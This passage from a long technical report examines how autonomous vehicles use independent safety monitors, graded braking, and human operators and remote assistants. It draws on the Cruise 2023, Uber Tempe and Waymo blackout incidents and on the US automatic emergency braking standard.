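Several companies describe some form of second channel. Waymo's 2021 safety report described a backup computer that could stop the car, and separate collision-avoidance systems that watched the road ahead and behind. In December 2025, Waymo added that an onboard layer validates the trajectories its neural network generates. Zoox describes a collision-avoidance system that runs alongside its main software and can stop the vehicle.

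Mobileye builds one picture of the road from cameras and another from radar and lidar. In 2024 it also described a decision rule with three parts, called primary, guardian and fallback. The car follows the primary's decision if the guardian accepts it, and otherwise follows the fallback's. No single error can cause a wrong decision, because the guardian rejects the primary's bad decisions, and the fallback still has a good decision if the guardian wrongly rejects the primary's. This gives the benefit of a majority vote without requiring three channels to choose the same path.

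Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end neural network, which turns sensor data directly into a trajectory, with a conventional driving system as a guardrail. In that car, the software provides driver assistance, so a human still supervises it.

End-to-end driving networks make a checker more attractive but harder to build. Developers can't easily inspect how the network reached its decision, and it may produce no object list for a checker to use. Terrosi and colleagues simulated a car driven by such a network, so their monitor could react only to what the car did. Certified control is poorly suited to these networks because it relies on the main software supplying evidence for its plan.

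Outsiders can confirm little beyond the general layout, and sometimes they cannot confirm even that. None of these companies appears to have published how often its second channel overrides the first, how many of those overrides were unnecessary, or how often both channels miss the same hazard. Even a company would find the last figure hard to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that both channels miss fewer than 1 hazard in 20,000, it would have to test about 60,000 hazards without a single joint miss.

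A crash sometimes gives a hint about whether a monitor is independent. When a Waymo car hit a utility pole in Phoenix in 2024, its main software had given the pole too low a damage score. If the car still had the separate collision-avoidance systems described in the 2021 report, they didn't prevent the collision either.

### The case for a single vision system

In August 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe because it is unclear which sensor to trust when their readings conflict with the cameras'. He said this ambiguity was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, and that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

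By 2026 Waymo was recalling software because of how its cars behaved in freeway construction zones, which weakens the claim about highways. The worry about disagreement between channels is more serious. In the Safety Shell tests, a conventional doer/checker braked at 8 metres per second squared for a pedestrian whom only one channel detected. Hanselaar and colleagues also note that every extra channel that can only stop the car is another source of needless stops.

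But those tests also suggest an answer to Musk's question. When the sensors disagree, the car can slow gently or choose a path that both channels show as free, without deciding which sensor is right. Removing a sensor ends the disagreement but doesn't settle which one was right. If low sun blinds the cameras on a car that has only cameras, no other type of sensor can reveal the error, and NHTSA is investigating Tesla over crashes in such conditions. Tesla's spurious braking also continued after the company dropped radar.

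Complexity is a better argument against separate channels. Each one adds parts that can fail, connections that need testing and commands that can conflict. Uber and Volvo initially had such problems with their radars and brake commands. A company that builds two perception systems also has less time and computing power for each.

Bansal and colleagues reply that a monitor doesn't need to duplicate everything. It has to detect that something is in the way, which simpler, verifiable methods can do with lidar, but it doesn't need to know whether the object is a cyclist or a shopping trolley. However, such a monitor would have more trouble telling a plastic bag from a rock, so its simplicity would lead to more false alarms.

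## What the vehicle does after the alarm

A monitor that mistakes plastic bags for rocks does less harm if it slows the car slightly each time than if it brakes to a stop. It must also leave the car somewhere safe and not start it moving again too soon.

### From a warning to a full stop

A warning is the mildest response, but it needs someone who can take over. An empty robotaxi can only warn people outside, with its horn or lights. Easing off the accelerator slows the car a little without startling anyone. Partial braking, at perhaps 2 or 3 metres per second squared, slows it more, and the monitor can cancel it if the danger disappears. Full braking is harder to undo, because at 7 metres per second squared the car loses 16 mph in the first second.

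Steering can avoid an obstacle that is too close to stop for. A car whose tyres can accelerate it sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds to move 2 metres sideways, at any speed. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 27 metres in that time but needs 64 metres to stop. At 10 metres per second, it needs 9 metres to swerve and only 7 to stop. But a monitor that steers must determine that the space beside the car is free and will stay free, which is hard for a simple system. In Tempe, Uber's plan to steer around the pedestrian was out of date within 0.3 seconds.

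The last response is a minimal risk condition. Cruise ranked its responses to faults by how much driving ability the car still had:

1. With a harmless fault, the car kept working until the end of its shift.
2. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it finished the trip under stricter limits and returned to the depot.
3. If its performance had suffered, it pulled over at the side of the road.
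4. If it had lost part of its main driving functions, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections.
5. If it had lost them all, it stopped quickly in its lane.

This scale is based on the assumption that a car that can still drive should get out of the way. Moving is sensible after most faults but dangerous if someone is under the car. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" does not necessarily minimize risk.

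### How gentle braking buys time

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) when its monitor detects a possible hazard 60 metres ahead. With the same 0.3-second brake delay and full braking as in the earlier examples, the car needs 34.6 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed, it will be that far from the possible hazard after 1.3 seconds, so the monitor has to decide by then.

If the car brakes gently while the monitor checks, it approaches the possible hazard more slowly and needs less distance to stop, so full braking can start later. The last column of this table assumes that the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes in the same way.

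| Braking during the check | Time to check | Speed lost by then | Gap lost to the car behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m/s² | 2.0 seconds | 7 mph | 5 m |
| 3 m/s² | 2.8 seconds | 17 mph | 11 m |

Braking at 2 metres per second squared gives the monitor 0.7 seconds more, or seven frames at ten frames a second. If the object is a hazard, the car can still stop short of it. A car that kept its speed and braked fully after the same two seconds would hit the object at about 31 mph. If the object is a bag, the car has lost 7 mph, and if it regains that speed at the same gentle rate, the trip takes about 0.3 seconds longer. Because a false alarm delays the trip so little, the cost rule allows gentle braking at a much lower probability of danger than it requires for an emergency stop.

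The benefit shrinks quickly if the monitor detects the object later. At 40 metres, it would have to decide on full braking before the gentle braking had taken effect. A child who runs out from behind a parked van leaves no time for a gentle stage, so the monitor has to be able to skip it. Gradual slowing also doesn't help once a crash is unavoidable, which is when Uber used it.

Gentle braking can also be phantom braking. The mildest events in NHTSA's Tesla investigation involved weaker braking than either example in the table, and a car that slows by 7 mph several times on every trip would probably draw the same complaints. Developers should count unnecessary gentle braking as a false alarm too. Otherwise, a monitor could seem to make fewer mistakes when its mistakes had only become milder.

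### Whether to consider the traffic behind

At 20 metres per second, a driver following half a second behind is 10 metres back. That gap covers the 5 metres lost at the gentler braking setting but not the 11 metres lost at the stronger one, unless the driver reacts faster or brakes harder. This is a reason for the monitor to check behind the car before setting the braking strength.

The vehicle has much less reason to avoid braking when it has confirmed that a pedestrian is ahead. If two cars of equal weight collide, each changes speed by roughly half their closing speed, and seat belts and bodywork protect the people inside. A pedestrian hit by a car takes on most of its speed and has no such protection. Braking is therefore usually right even if the car behind may hit the vehicle. The choice is much harder when a motorcyclist, who is also unprotected, is close behind.

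Information about traffic behind can be wrong, as Cruise suspected in its separate hard-braking recall, so it would be safer to let it change only the early stage of braking. With a vehicle close behind, the monitor could brake earlier and more gently, and the brake lights would alert the following driver before any hard braking. In the 2 metres per second squared example, the gentle stage lasts about two seconds, which is longer than the assumed reaction time. If the rear sensors were wrong, the car would slow a little unnecessarily but would still brake fully for a confirmed pedestrian.

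### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In the most serious crash in Cruise's history, a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe injured someone. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and filed a law firm's report and a redacted version of Exponent's review with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from the two reports. He advises readers to assume that both present the events as favourably to Cruise as possible.

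At about 9:29 pm, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
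| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane as it accelerates through about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands about 6.5 metres ahead of the robotaxi, which is travelling at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to command braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
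| +5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers a second stop |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the first impact. The woman landed in the lane at that moment, so a car that had not already slowed would have needed to react instantly. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

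Koopman puts more weight on the earlier warning. The robotaxi had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility that they might hit each other. A rough calculation suggests that if the robotaxi had begun braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, within 0.3 seconds of the Nissan's impact, it would have been about 10 metres away and travelling at 9 mph when the pedestrian landed. It could then have stopped in less than 3 metres. This assumes that the software recognised the first collision immediately.

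After the robotaxi hit her, its software had to either keep the car in place or pull it over. The software correctly detected a collision but got the position wrong, classifying it as a side collision, because the car's own body blocked the lidar's view of everything but her raised leg. After a side collision, Cruise's rules called for the car to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place.

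The software's failure to keep classifying her as a pedestrian did not cause the car to pull over. Cruise's collision rules treated anything that was not a vehicle, including unidentified objects, as a possible pedestrian. The rules therefore let the car drive on after hitting a possible pedestrian if the impact seemed to be from the side. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

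Evidence that someone was trapped grew during the pull-over. Her legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. About two seconds into the manoeuvre, her body resisted the car's motion enough to activate traction control. The car later stopped after its software registered a wheel problem, but the software still had not recognised that she was there. Koopman cites the law firm's report that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

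On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that Cruise had not told it about the pull-over. Cruise paused driverless operations elsewhere too, and on 2 November it filed a recall of 950 vehicles. According to the recall report, the software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still. Cruise said its new software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It promised to install the update before resuming driverless service, but the update got little testing on the road before Cruise closed.

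### When stopped robotaxis get in the way

Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced Cruise's decision to make its cars move out of traffic so quickly. The criticism had a basis, because cars that stop and wait can block streets and delay ambulances.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended service in the area and had its cars pull over and park.

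SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times, and that police or other emergency crews moved at least two cars themselves. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo described the obstructions as a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFMTA, the city's transport agency, said that its records could not show all the effects on emergency response.

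The number of stalled cars is also uncertain. SFCTA reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo told the state regulator that only 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The higher figure may be a count of stoppages rather than cars, which would mean an average of nearly two per car.

Asking for confirmation is a cautious choice for one car at one junction, but it works much less well when hundreds of cars request it at once, because one power cut can then disable much of a fleet. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which remote help may depend on. Koopman and the engineering professor Missy Cummings want operators of large fleets to meet extra permit conditions for such events, according to *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness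 During Crises* (Roy, 2025).

Waymo responded with software that gives its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". By a city hearing in March 2026, it had also given its emergency hotline staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency. It declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had per car. Requesting confirmation less often should leave fewer cars stalled, but it also reduces human checks on the software's judgement. Waymo does not appear to have published data on whether the change led to more unsafe crossings.

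Other obstructions followed. In Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car stopped across a street and briefly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* reports that a police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and got the car moved to a nearby garage. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday. Better handling of dark signals would not prevent that. A few days later, NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from their makers, according to Moon (2026) in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*.

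### When staying still is the safer default

Before a monitor stops a car for an uncertain hazard, it should determine where the car will come to rest. A few more metres of slow driving may keep the car off a railway crossing or out of a fire station's exit. The monitor should also consider whether the car will be able to leave again without remote help, and whether the same problem is about to stop many other cars. These checks should not delay braking for a person directly ahead.

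Koopman's minimum requirement before a stopped car moves again is that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, is unambiguous. An empty space in the sensor data isn't enough, because a person who has just disappeared from view may be too close to detect. The monitor should also determine whether the car has hit anything.

After a possible collision with a person, the safer default is for the car to stay still. Blocking a lane usually causes harm over minutes, while moving a car with someone underneath can cause severe injuries within seconds. In San Francisco, Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited briefly, the staff would have had a chance to keep it still.

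A separate monitor could enforce this by holding the brakes after contact with anything that might be a person until a human has checked. The Cruise car had already detected the collision and treated the object as a possible pedestrian, so this rule would have kept it still despite the wrong impact position and the faulty map. The rule would also strand cars that had hit a traffic cone or a cardboard box, so the operator would need enough staff to release them quickly. Exceptions for dangers such as fire or an approaching train would be reasonable, but each one would add a decision that the software could get wrong.

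If a car has stopped without hitting anything and can locate everyone nearby, there is less reason to keep it where it is. At a traffic light that has gone out, or in front of an ambulance, it should move slowly to a clear place at the kerb, because blocking the road there is more dangerous than moving.

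## People as safety monitors

Someone deciding whether a stopped robotaxi may move again can take several minutes. Developers have also relied on people to prevent crashes, when a person often has only a second or two to act.

### What each human monitor can do in two seconds

A *test operator* sits in the driver's seat of a car under development and can take over with the wheel and pedals. An *attendant* rides in the passenger seat of a robotaxi. A *remote assistant* helps from a control room over a mobile connection.

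| Human monitor | Controls | Within one or two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Test operator | Steering wheel and pedals | Can brake hard or swerve, if already watching the road |
| Attendant | Usually a command to stop or pull over | Can request a stop, but the car's software carries it out |
| Remote assistant | Advice to the software or, at some companies, remote driving | Usually nothing, because the assistant must first connect and understand the scene |

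Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). If a test operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 59 metres to stop. With the automatic monitor in the earlier examples, it needed 34.6 metres.

The operator also has to judge whether the software is about to brake by itself. If the software normally brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it starts braking 67 metres before the obstacle. An operator who waits to see whether it brakes then has 8 metres, or 0.4 seconds, to recognise that it hasn't. Taking over earlier means sometimes interrupting software that was working properly, which is the human equivalent of a false alarm.

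### The operator in Tempe

Uber's test car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before it killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, and it was moving for 31.5 of them. The NTSB analysed video of the operator and found that she spent 34 per cent of the moving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened a lap later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before it.

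The NTSB concluded that the backup driver was looking at her personal phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

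The NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped short of Herzberg by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. The car left the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and from there Herzberg was in a driver's normal field of view. The NTSB allowed that a driver still coming round the bend might not have looked towards the median. In a police test at the same hour of night, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres).

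This estimate seems to give the operator slightly too little time. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds available, but a braking car covers less ground in 2.1 seconds than one at constant speed. If the brakes took 0.7 seconds to reach full strength, the operator had about 2.4 seconds to start braking. With a 1.5-second reaction time, she would have had to notice Herzberg within about 0.9 seconds of leaving the bend, which is possible but leaves little margin.

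The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. The others were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

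### Automation complacency and Uber's supervision

*Automation complacency* is the tendency of people to monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. The operator had driven this route in autonomous mode more than 70 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving the software can make the person monitoring it less reliable.

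Suppose, as a made-up example, that the software makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the operator catches 90 per cent of them, so one gets through every 10,000 miles. If better software errs only every 10,000 miles but the operator now catches half of the errors, one gets through every 20,000 miles. Making the software ten times safer has made the car with its operator only twice as safe. Terrosi and colleagues found a similar loss with an automatic monitor, although boredom could not have been the cause.

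Uber banned phone use and told operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber seldom checked the video. From April 2017 to February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award a few months before the crash. Uber couldn't supply records of when it had checked for phone use, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

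Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this increased the demands on the remaining operator, who had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed a colleague who could help watch the road and whose presence could remind the operator to pay attention to it.

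When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. In Tempe, a chime after three seconds of looking away would have sounded three seconds before impact. If the operator had taken 1.5 seconds to react, she would have braked at about the last moment when the car could still stop. The reports to supervisors might have helped more, because her earlier glances away from the road would have alerted them to the problem well before the crash.

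### Experiments on attention, takeovers and false alarms

Psychologists have studied this kind of lapse since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and had to report occasional double steps. According to *Underload on the Road*, later research found that detection in such tasks falls mainly during the first 15 minutes and then levels off. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent within 30 minutes.

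Similar declines occur in simulated automated driving. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people watch for dangerously positioned vehicles at junctions during a 40-minute drive. As the drive went on, participants missed more of these hazards and reacted more slowly. Breaks every two hours, like those Uber introduced, would come too late to prevent a decline that starts within minutes. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* says that people whose attention has lapsed in this way are also likely to turn to other tasks.

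Drivers also need time to take over after an alert. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car when asked to do so in a non-emergency. People respond faster when the situation is urgent. A review by Zhang and colleagues (2019) of 129 studies found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 54 metres. Takeovers were slower when drivers were holding a phone or looking away from the road.

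About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the Tempe operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alert for Herzberg came only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's software first registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but even an alert at that point would have been too late for a typical takeover.

Alerting operators earlier would cause more false alarms, which affect how people respond to later alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students' work on another task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were real. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, so when half the alarms were real, they responded to about half of them.

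The sensitive monitor in the invented fleet raised 99 real alarms and 1,000 false ones. If it alerted a person instead of braking, and that person responded to only 9 per cent of its alarms, they would act on about 9 of the 99 emergencies. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a driver can look at the road to check an alarm and has much more to lose than a student in a laboratory. But checking takes time, and a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres in half a second.

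In Lees and Lee's experiment, false alarms reduced drivers' trust and willingness to respond only when drivers couldn't connect them to anything. A monitor that alerts people should therefore indicate what it has detected, so that they can tell whether it misjudged a real pedestrian or reacted to nothing.

People have a reason to keep watching the road when their alarm often misses hazards, but they may come to rely on it if it almost never does. Each improvement in the alarm may change how closely people watch, so developers can't simply add the machine's hit rate to a fixed human hit rate.

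### Was Uber's arrangement bound to fail?

Marc Green, a psychologist who has served as an expert witness, argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB contradicted itself. It described people as very poor at monitoring reliable automation, yet it named the operator as the probable cause of the crash. In his view, no one could watch the same uneventful route attentively for more than 70 laps, and Uber had far more time, knowledge and resources to prevent the crash than the operator did. He suggests that investigators tend to blame whoever had the last chance to act.

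The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Newsday quotes the prosecutor as saying that the operator had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when". Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber.

Both sides have a point. Fatigue and boredom make lapses likely, but an operator is still responsible for putting away a phone she knows is forbidden. Punishing her, though, does little to keep the next operator attentive through dozens of uneventful laps. Eighteen operators had been caught despite infrequent checks, so Uber had good reason to expect that others would do the same, and it could have acted on that before anyone died.

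Green also makes the stronger claim that the operator's looking away had no effect on the outcome. He argues that few people supervising such a car would have avoided Herzberg, because she wore dark clothes and approached from the side in an unlikely place. He may be right that many would not have stopped in time, but they could still have reduced the harm. An operator who noticed her 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.5 seconds later would have hit her at about 28 mph instead of 39, assuming the braking built up as before.

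Green adds that the operator could have expected a timely request to take over. Uber's instructions, however, required operators to watch the road and intervene on their own initiative. People may still learn to wait for a request if the car usually drives without help.

### Tesla's attendants since June 2025

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an attendant in the front passenger seat. Videos of early rides showed on-screen buttons for pulling over and stopping in the lane. Attendants often kept a hand on the door release, which some viewers took to be an emergency stop. Tesla doesn't appear to have published how these controls work or how quickly the car responds to them. An attendant could reach for the steering wheel, but it isn't clear that this would help. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reports that in the cars that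 later ran without attendants, the software ignores a passenger who pulls on the wheel.

In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counts nine reported crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one per 55,000 miles. American drivers average one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or perhaps one per 200,000 when unreported crashes are included. Tesla's rate is about nine times the first figure and about four times the second. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 30,000 miles to one per 120,000. Companies must also report minor contacts that a private driver might never mention.

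Those nine crashes happened despite the attendants, but we can't infer from them how many others the attendants prevented. Jacobs notes that Tesla's heavy redactions also make it hard to tell software errors from late interventions.

Tesla began testing cars without anyone inside in December 2025 and offered rides without attendants to the public early in 2026, at first with employees apparently following in chase cars. A person in a chase car is behind the robotaxi, which may block their view of a pedestrian. The change was slow, and by March only four of the 37 robotaxis in Austin had appeared on the road without attendants in the previous 30 days, according to a tracking site cited in Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that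 the Austin fleet seemed to be operating fully autonomously.

Tesla has since started a driverless service with the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi without a steering wheel. Cybercabs crashed eight times in the service's first two months, according to an Electrek count cited in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). A crash rate can't be calculated from that count without the number of miles driven. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a financial-style analysis on a personal blog, claims that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its mileage.

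Nobody appears to have published crash rates for Tesla's cars with and without attendants on comparable roads. A simple comparison of the two groups could mislead, because Tesla would probably remove attendants first where its software worked best. The cars without attendants might then crash less often even if attendants prevented many crashes.

### Remote assistants

Most robotaxi companies use remote staff only to advise the driving software, as Waymo did during the San Francisco power cut. Tesla also lets remote staff drive. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin while remote staff were driving. In July 2025, a human monitor in the car asked for help, and the remote operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, a remote operator drove another car into a construction barricade at about 9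 mph. That car also had a human monitor on board, and neither monitor prevented the collision. Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in NHTSA's crash reports published by November 2026.

Remote driving adds a transmission delay to the driver's reaction time. If the video and the command together take 0.3 seconds, a car travels an extra 1.2 metres at 9 mph before it responds, and an extra 6 metres at 45 mph. Distances are also harder to judge through a few cameras, and the connection can fail. Remote driving is therefore better suited to moving a stranded car at walking pace than to avoiding a collision.

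### How independent a human monitor is

A test operator shares no sensors, software or training data with the car, and can press the brake pedal. Such a person could have caught Uber's relabelling error, because someone looking at Herzberg would have seen a woman crossing the road however the software classified her. An attendant also sees the road directly but relies on the car to carry out the command to stop. A remote assistant also depends on the car's cameras and connection, so one fault can disable the software and prevent the assistant from helping.

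Even a test operator isn't fully independent of the software, because operators become less attentive when it drives well for a long time. A developer that counts on an operator to catch 90 per cent of errors should measure that figure again as the software improves. It could test operators on a closed track by staging rare failures late in long drives, without telling them when to expect one. It should also count needless takeovers, since an operator who brakes at every doubt will catch more errors but also brake unnecessarily more often.

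Human monitors are most useful when a problem develops slowly or requires understanding something unusual, such as a flooded street or, as in Cruise's 2023 crash, a person trapped under the car. They can't replace automatic braking when a pedestrian steps out two seconds ahead of the car. Uber relied on its operator for emergency braking when it suppressed its own system's and switched off Volvo's, so when she looked down, no automatic system was set to brake hard.

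## How both errors are tested, regulated and counted

Uber was free to switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) in 2018 because no US rule required cars to have it. In May 2024 NHTSA issued such a rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), for new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. Its tests cover missed hazards much more thoroughly than false alarms.

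### The tests in the US standard

In the tests for missed hazards, a car drives along a track towards a dummy vehicle or pedestrian and fails if it touches it. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, from the online copy of US federal regulations, gives these speeds in kilometres per hour, converted here:

| What is ahead | Car's speed if the driver does nothing | Car's speed if the driver brakes too weakly |
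|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 6–50 mph | 43–62 mph |
| Car moving at 12 mph | 25–50 mph | 43–62 mph |
| Car that starts braking, 12 to 40 metres ahead | 31 or 50 mph | 31 or 50 mph |
| Adult crossing from the right | 6–37 mph | Not tested |
| Adult crossing quickly from the left | 6–37 mph | Not tested |
| Child coming out from behind parked cars | 6–31 mph | Not tested |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 6–34 mph | Not tested |
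| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 6–40 mph | Not tested |

Three of the pedestrian tests are also run in the dark: an adult crossing from the right, an adult standing still, and an adult walking ahead of the car. The AEB must operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, but NHTSA doesn't test whether it avoids contact at those speeds.

None of these tests reproduces the fatal crashes at Williston, Delray Beach or Tempe. Every dummy vehicle faces the same way as the test car, so no test includes a semitrailer crossing the car's path. The adult pedestrian crosses from the left only in daylight, whereas Elaine Herzberg crossed from the left at night, in front of a car going faster than any in the pedestrian tests.

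To test for false braking, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, then between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. It fails if it adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the driver's own braking. That limit allows braking that passengers would notice. In the mildest events in NHTSA's Tesla investigation, cars lost 10 mph over three seconds, which is about 0.15 g, so a car that braked that hard for the steel plate would pass.

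The standard has 20 tests for missed hazards and four for false braking, if each combination of scene, lighting and driver braking counts as a separate test. A car that braked hard for one in every 20 steel plates would pass both steel-plate tests about 90 per cent of the time.

The tests use a dry track and clean sensors, with no rain, fog, low sun ahead or bridge overhead. These conditions make the tests repeatable, but they leave out the glare and shadows that cause many real errors. Land Line reports that truckers have complained of false braking for overpass shadows and for guardrails on curves, and the tests for light vehicles include neither.

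The standard makes no exception for automated driving systems, so a robotaxi within the weight limit would also need automatic emergency braking (AEB). But the AEB may share sensors and software with the driving system. The AEB must detect its own malfunctions, including blocked sensors, and warn the operator. Manufacturers may not give ordinary owners a switch to turn it off, but it may turn off when another system would interfere with it. Since Uber's and Volvo's radars interfered with each other, this exception might have allowed Uber to turn off Volvo's AEB.

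### The dispute over false braking

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' association, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, as did Toyota and Volkswagen. They argued that a car that must avoid all contact at these speeds has to brake earlier, when a collision is less certain. Toyota added that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends. Volkswagen said that pedestrians often change course to avoid a car, so early braking would sometimes be needless and cause rear-end crashes.

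The test with the child leaves little time for recognition. The child walks at 1.4 metres per second and may have only 2.2 metres between the edge of the parked cars and the middle of the test car's path, which takes about 1.6 seconds to cover. With the brakes from the earlier examples, a car at 31 mph has to decide to brake 1.3 seconds before impact. That leaves about 0.3 seconds to recognise the child, close to the 0.35 seconds that the Alliance calculated in a simulation. A filter that waits for three frames at ten frames a second would use 0.2 seconds of that time.

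Carmakers also wanted NHTSA to allow repeated attempts, such as five passes in seven runs. A car that avoids contact 99 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of failing at least one of 20 runs. Without retries, a manufacturer therefore needs a safety margin, and making the AEB more sensitive is one way to get it.

NHTSA rejected these requests in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). It called the objections largely speculative because the carmakers had no data showing that false braking would increase, and it knew of none. Its analysis assumed that the rate of false braking would stay the same. NHTSA estimated that the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs, so it thought a rise in rear-end crashes was unlikely to cancel them. It could deal with individual faults through defect investigations and recalls,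 as it had before.

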